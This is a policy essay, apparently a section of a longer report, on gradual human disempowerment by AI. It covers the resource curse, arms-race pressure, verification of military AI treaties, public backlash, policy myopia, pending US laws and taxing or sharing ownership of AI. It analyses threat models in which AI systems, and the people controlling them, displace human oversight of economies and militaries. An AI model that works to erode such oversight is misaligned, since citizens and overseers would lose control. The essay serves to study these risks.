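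Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining provides about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. Drago and Laine write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' figures start to look like these. But Norway, one of the best-governed countries in the world, has almost the same figure as Congo, one of the poorest. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* fairly objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything, but those differences are also a reason not to use the revenue share as a warning sign.

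Drago and Laine also quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare a better-matched pair of countries, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995 to 2014 | About $8,000 a year | About $8,000 a year |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
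| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which seems inconsistent with these figures. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on their people when they fear losing power. That offers little reassurance about AI, because a ruler with automated police would have less to fear.

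Neither country was a democracy, so we can't learn from them whether resource money destroys one. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner reviewed five decades of research on that question and found much less agreement than the phrase "resource curse" suggests. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. Oil helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela, although that democracy later collapsed, and the oil producers Indonesia and Mexico became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner conclude that any political curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it disappears once they correct for survivorship bias.

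Other studies they describe do find harm. One found that autocracies dependent on natural resources were less likely than other autocracies to become democracies. Another found that American states with more oil and coal income had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. So resource money may do more to keep autocrats in office than to bring down democracies, which would be bad for people who live under autocrats but mildly reassuring for everyone else.

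Norway is the most hopeful case. It had been a democracy for decades before it found oil. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, describes how it brought the new wealth under political control, with heavy state involvement in production and a tax system that guaranteed the state a large share. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) call Norway the prime example of a country that combined resource wealth with high growth and low inequality. Other resource-rich countries have succeeded too. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, observes that for every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana.

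Norway still needs its people, however, who earn most of the country's income outside the oil industry and staff its army, police and courts. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because it could replace people in all of these roles, keeps improving and never runs out. The oil states are therefore evidence of what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes, but no country has yet stopped needing their labour and obedience as well.

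### Rivalry between states

A government that wants to protect people may still hesitate to do it alone. Suppose two equally rich countries adopt AI, but one does so more slowly to keep people in charge. If the careful country grows by 8% a year and its rival by 10%, the rival's economy is 44% larger after 20 years. Many voters might accept that. If the rates are 20% and 30%, the rival's economy is five times as large, and people in the careful country may no longer feel safe. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries where people have the least power.

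The pressure to replace people with AI is greatest in the armed forces, where losing to a faster opponent can be fatal. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect commanders to conclude that AI is faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, and that refusing to use it would be irresponsible. Each time AI replaces an operator, operations become harder for the remaining people to follow.

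An incident in September 1983 shows the danger of automating control of weapons. Soviet warning satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and reported a false alarm instead of an attack. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might sensibly insist that its enemies keep people in control of their weapons, because a human enemy is less frightening than an automated one.

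That shared interest could support a treaty, but each side would have to check that the other was obeying it. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can tell a banned AI system from a permitted one in this way. Governments would first have to agree which capabilities to ban and how to test for them. They would also have to decide which code, training data, logs and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) inspectors could see without learning military secrets.

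Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI, since inspectors can at least count it. They have not yet tested whether it tracks the danger closely enough. Even from a perfect count, inspectors would learn little about human control. An inspector could confirm that a weapon fires only when an officer presses a button, but not that the officer has enough time and information to decide against firing.

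Arms control treaties have a mixed record. Nuclear treaties eliminated whole classes of weapons, but New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system, because private companies do much of the biological research, laboratories all over the world can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. The same is true of AI research, so Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with measures that build confidence, such as sharing information about military research.

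### Whether people would resist

Rivalry and lobbying might stop governments from acting, but the public could still force them to. The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenarios leave this out. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and treat people as onlookers while society slides towards catastrophe. Large technological changes have usually provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s.

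Jedlička wants such scenarios to specify the social mechanisms involved, the recurring ways people and institutions respond to a technology. One is interpretation. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A belief that AI will take people's power could instead lead people to prevent it. Another mechanism is mobilisation, which could set "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on AI, against the people it has pushed out. Jedlička also doubts that people everywhere would lose power in the same way, because institutions differ, and the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently.

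Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that comes from people expecting very powerful AI rather than from the AI itself. It could redirect or even halt AI development before such AI exists.

In the formula above, resistance is a negative number that the scenarios omit. If each point of lost influence leads people to lose another 0.9 points, but their resistance recovers 0.4, the net further loss is 0.5 and the total loss falls from 100 points to 20. Jedlička is right that a forecast can't just set resistance to zero, but doesn't estimate how large it is. Jedlička also concedes that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that failed uprisings can strengthen those in power.

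Kulveit and colleagues wrote before this critique, but their paper contains a partial answer. They list many ways people could intervene, so they don't assume that nobody will try. They argue that intervening becomes harder as people lose income and states gain tools to prevent unrest. The machine-breakers fit that account rather well, since the British government sent soldiers against them and the machines stayed in use.

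Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. The studios still needed writers, so the strike cost them money. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. But their strikes will work only while employers need them, so it matters a great deal whether the backlash comes before AI can do their jobs.

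### Whether governments would look in the right place

People might react strongly but to the wrong things. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen in three stages while elections continue. First, AI systems that select news to attract attention make dramatic events look more urgent than slow ones, so governments spend their time on crises. Then the staff who studied long-term problems move to emergency work or leave, and the government can no longer plan without AI. Finally, the AI systems keep applying the values that people gave them years earlier, and nobody has the expertise to challenge them.

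In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as giving people a way to contest AI decisions, delay it to 25 to 35 years. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and there is no real case to test the model against. The delay is therefore more informative than the dates, though neither is a forecast. Ten or fifteen extra years would be very valuable if people used them to find a better remedy.

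Sahoo's remedies include budgets for long-term work that politicians can't raid in a crisis, major decisions that only people may make, and limits on corporate political spending. However, a short-sighted legislature would have to pass them. Legislatures have sometimes limited their own powers, for example by making central banks independent, but usually after a painful experience such as high inflation, and a slow loss of human influence may never cause a similar shock.

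### What voters and lawmakers have done so far

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, while 8% said it is developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The poll doesn't show what people would give up to slow it down.

In November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost almost all of them. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). These voters were defending their claim to energy and water against AI companies, even if few of them were thinking about who will run the economy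 in 2050. Losing that contest is one way people could become poor in a rich economy. However, a local ban may only move the data centre to another county.

State laws target AI developers' safety practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois will require independent annual audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

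Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

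| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres | Voters backed nearly all of them | Competition for energy, water and land |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | In force or starting in January 2027 | Dangerous models |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Dangerous models, with some effect on competition |

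The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem of competition. A limit that binds every American developer would let each of them slow down without falling behind the others, though they could still fall behind foreign developers. Liability would make developers pay for errors that firms now have little reason to check for, but the wholesaler that stopped reviewing its orders would not have to pay.

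None of these measures changes who owns AI companies or requires anyone to keep a fallback. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still replace a million workers. The laws may help indirectly by giving regulators expertise and making inspections of AI companies routine, which later laws could build on.

Waiting also makes it politically harder to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as people come to depend on AI, the downsides of restraining it will be much more visible than the risks of carrying on. Many people may also come to love it, as a companion or as a source of new medicines. The paper suggests stopping the development of new systems but letting people keep using existing ones. It would be far easier to persuade voters to accept this, although firms could go on handing decisions to the systems they already had.

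### Taxes, shares and better measurements

Several proposals deal directly with ownership and income. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and for passing it before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Myerson would tax AI to pay for human education, because people will invest less in their skills if employers pay less for those skills. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest using such taxes to subsidise human participation in important industries.

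A common objection to taxing AI is that AI companies would shrink or move abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tested both claims in a model. When the supply of AI responded to the tax, output fell to about 78% of its untaxed level, and the government collected 5% to 25% less than it would have if supply had not responded. But revenue kept rising with the tax rate. Companies could avoid a tax based on server location by moving their servers abroad, but this did not help them avoid a tax on the value of AI services used by customers in the country. A country with no AI companies could therefore still raise money from AI. The lost output is a bigger problem, because a government that fears its rivals will be reluctant to accept an economy 22% smaller.

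Shared ownership could raise as much money as a tax. If AI companies earned $5 trillion a year and paid it all out, a public fund with 20% of the shares could give $4,000 a year to each of 250 million adults, the same amount that a 20% tax on the profits would provide. The fund could also vote at shareholder meetings, but a government that controlled it could stop the payments as easily as it could repeal a tax. People's payments would be safer from the government if they owned the shares themselves. But they might sell them, as many Russians sold the privatisation vouchers they received in 1992, often for very little. A ban on selling would prevent that as long as later governments kept it.

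Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful so that people don't have to depend on others' generosity. They want developers to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and later to give everyone an AI that serves them personally. This would preserve people's bargaining power as long as a person with an AI outperforms an AI alone. After that, keeping the person would cost firms extra.

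Governments will also need to know whether any of this is working. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income separately from that of other capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex laws have become and how much AI is used to write and apply them. Some of these numbers would be easy to fake, since a company can count any decision as human if an employee signed it. A regulator could get a more accurate figure by planting errors in AI recommendations, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for reviewers, and counting how many the employees catch.

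Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because firms will work harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them, and a country that adopts such a rule alone falls behind. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.
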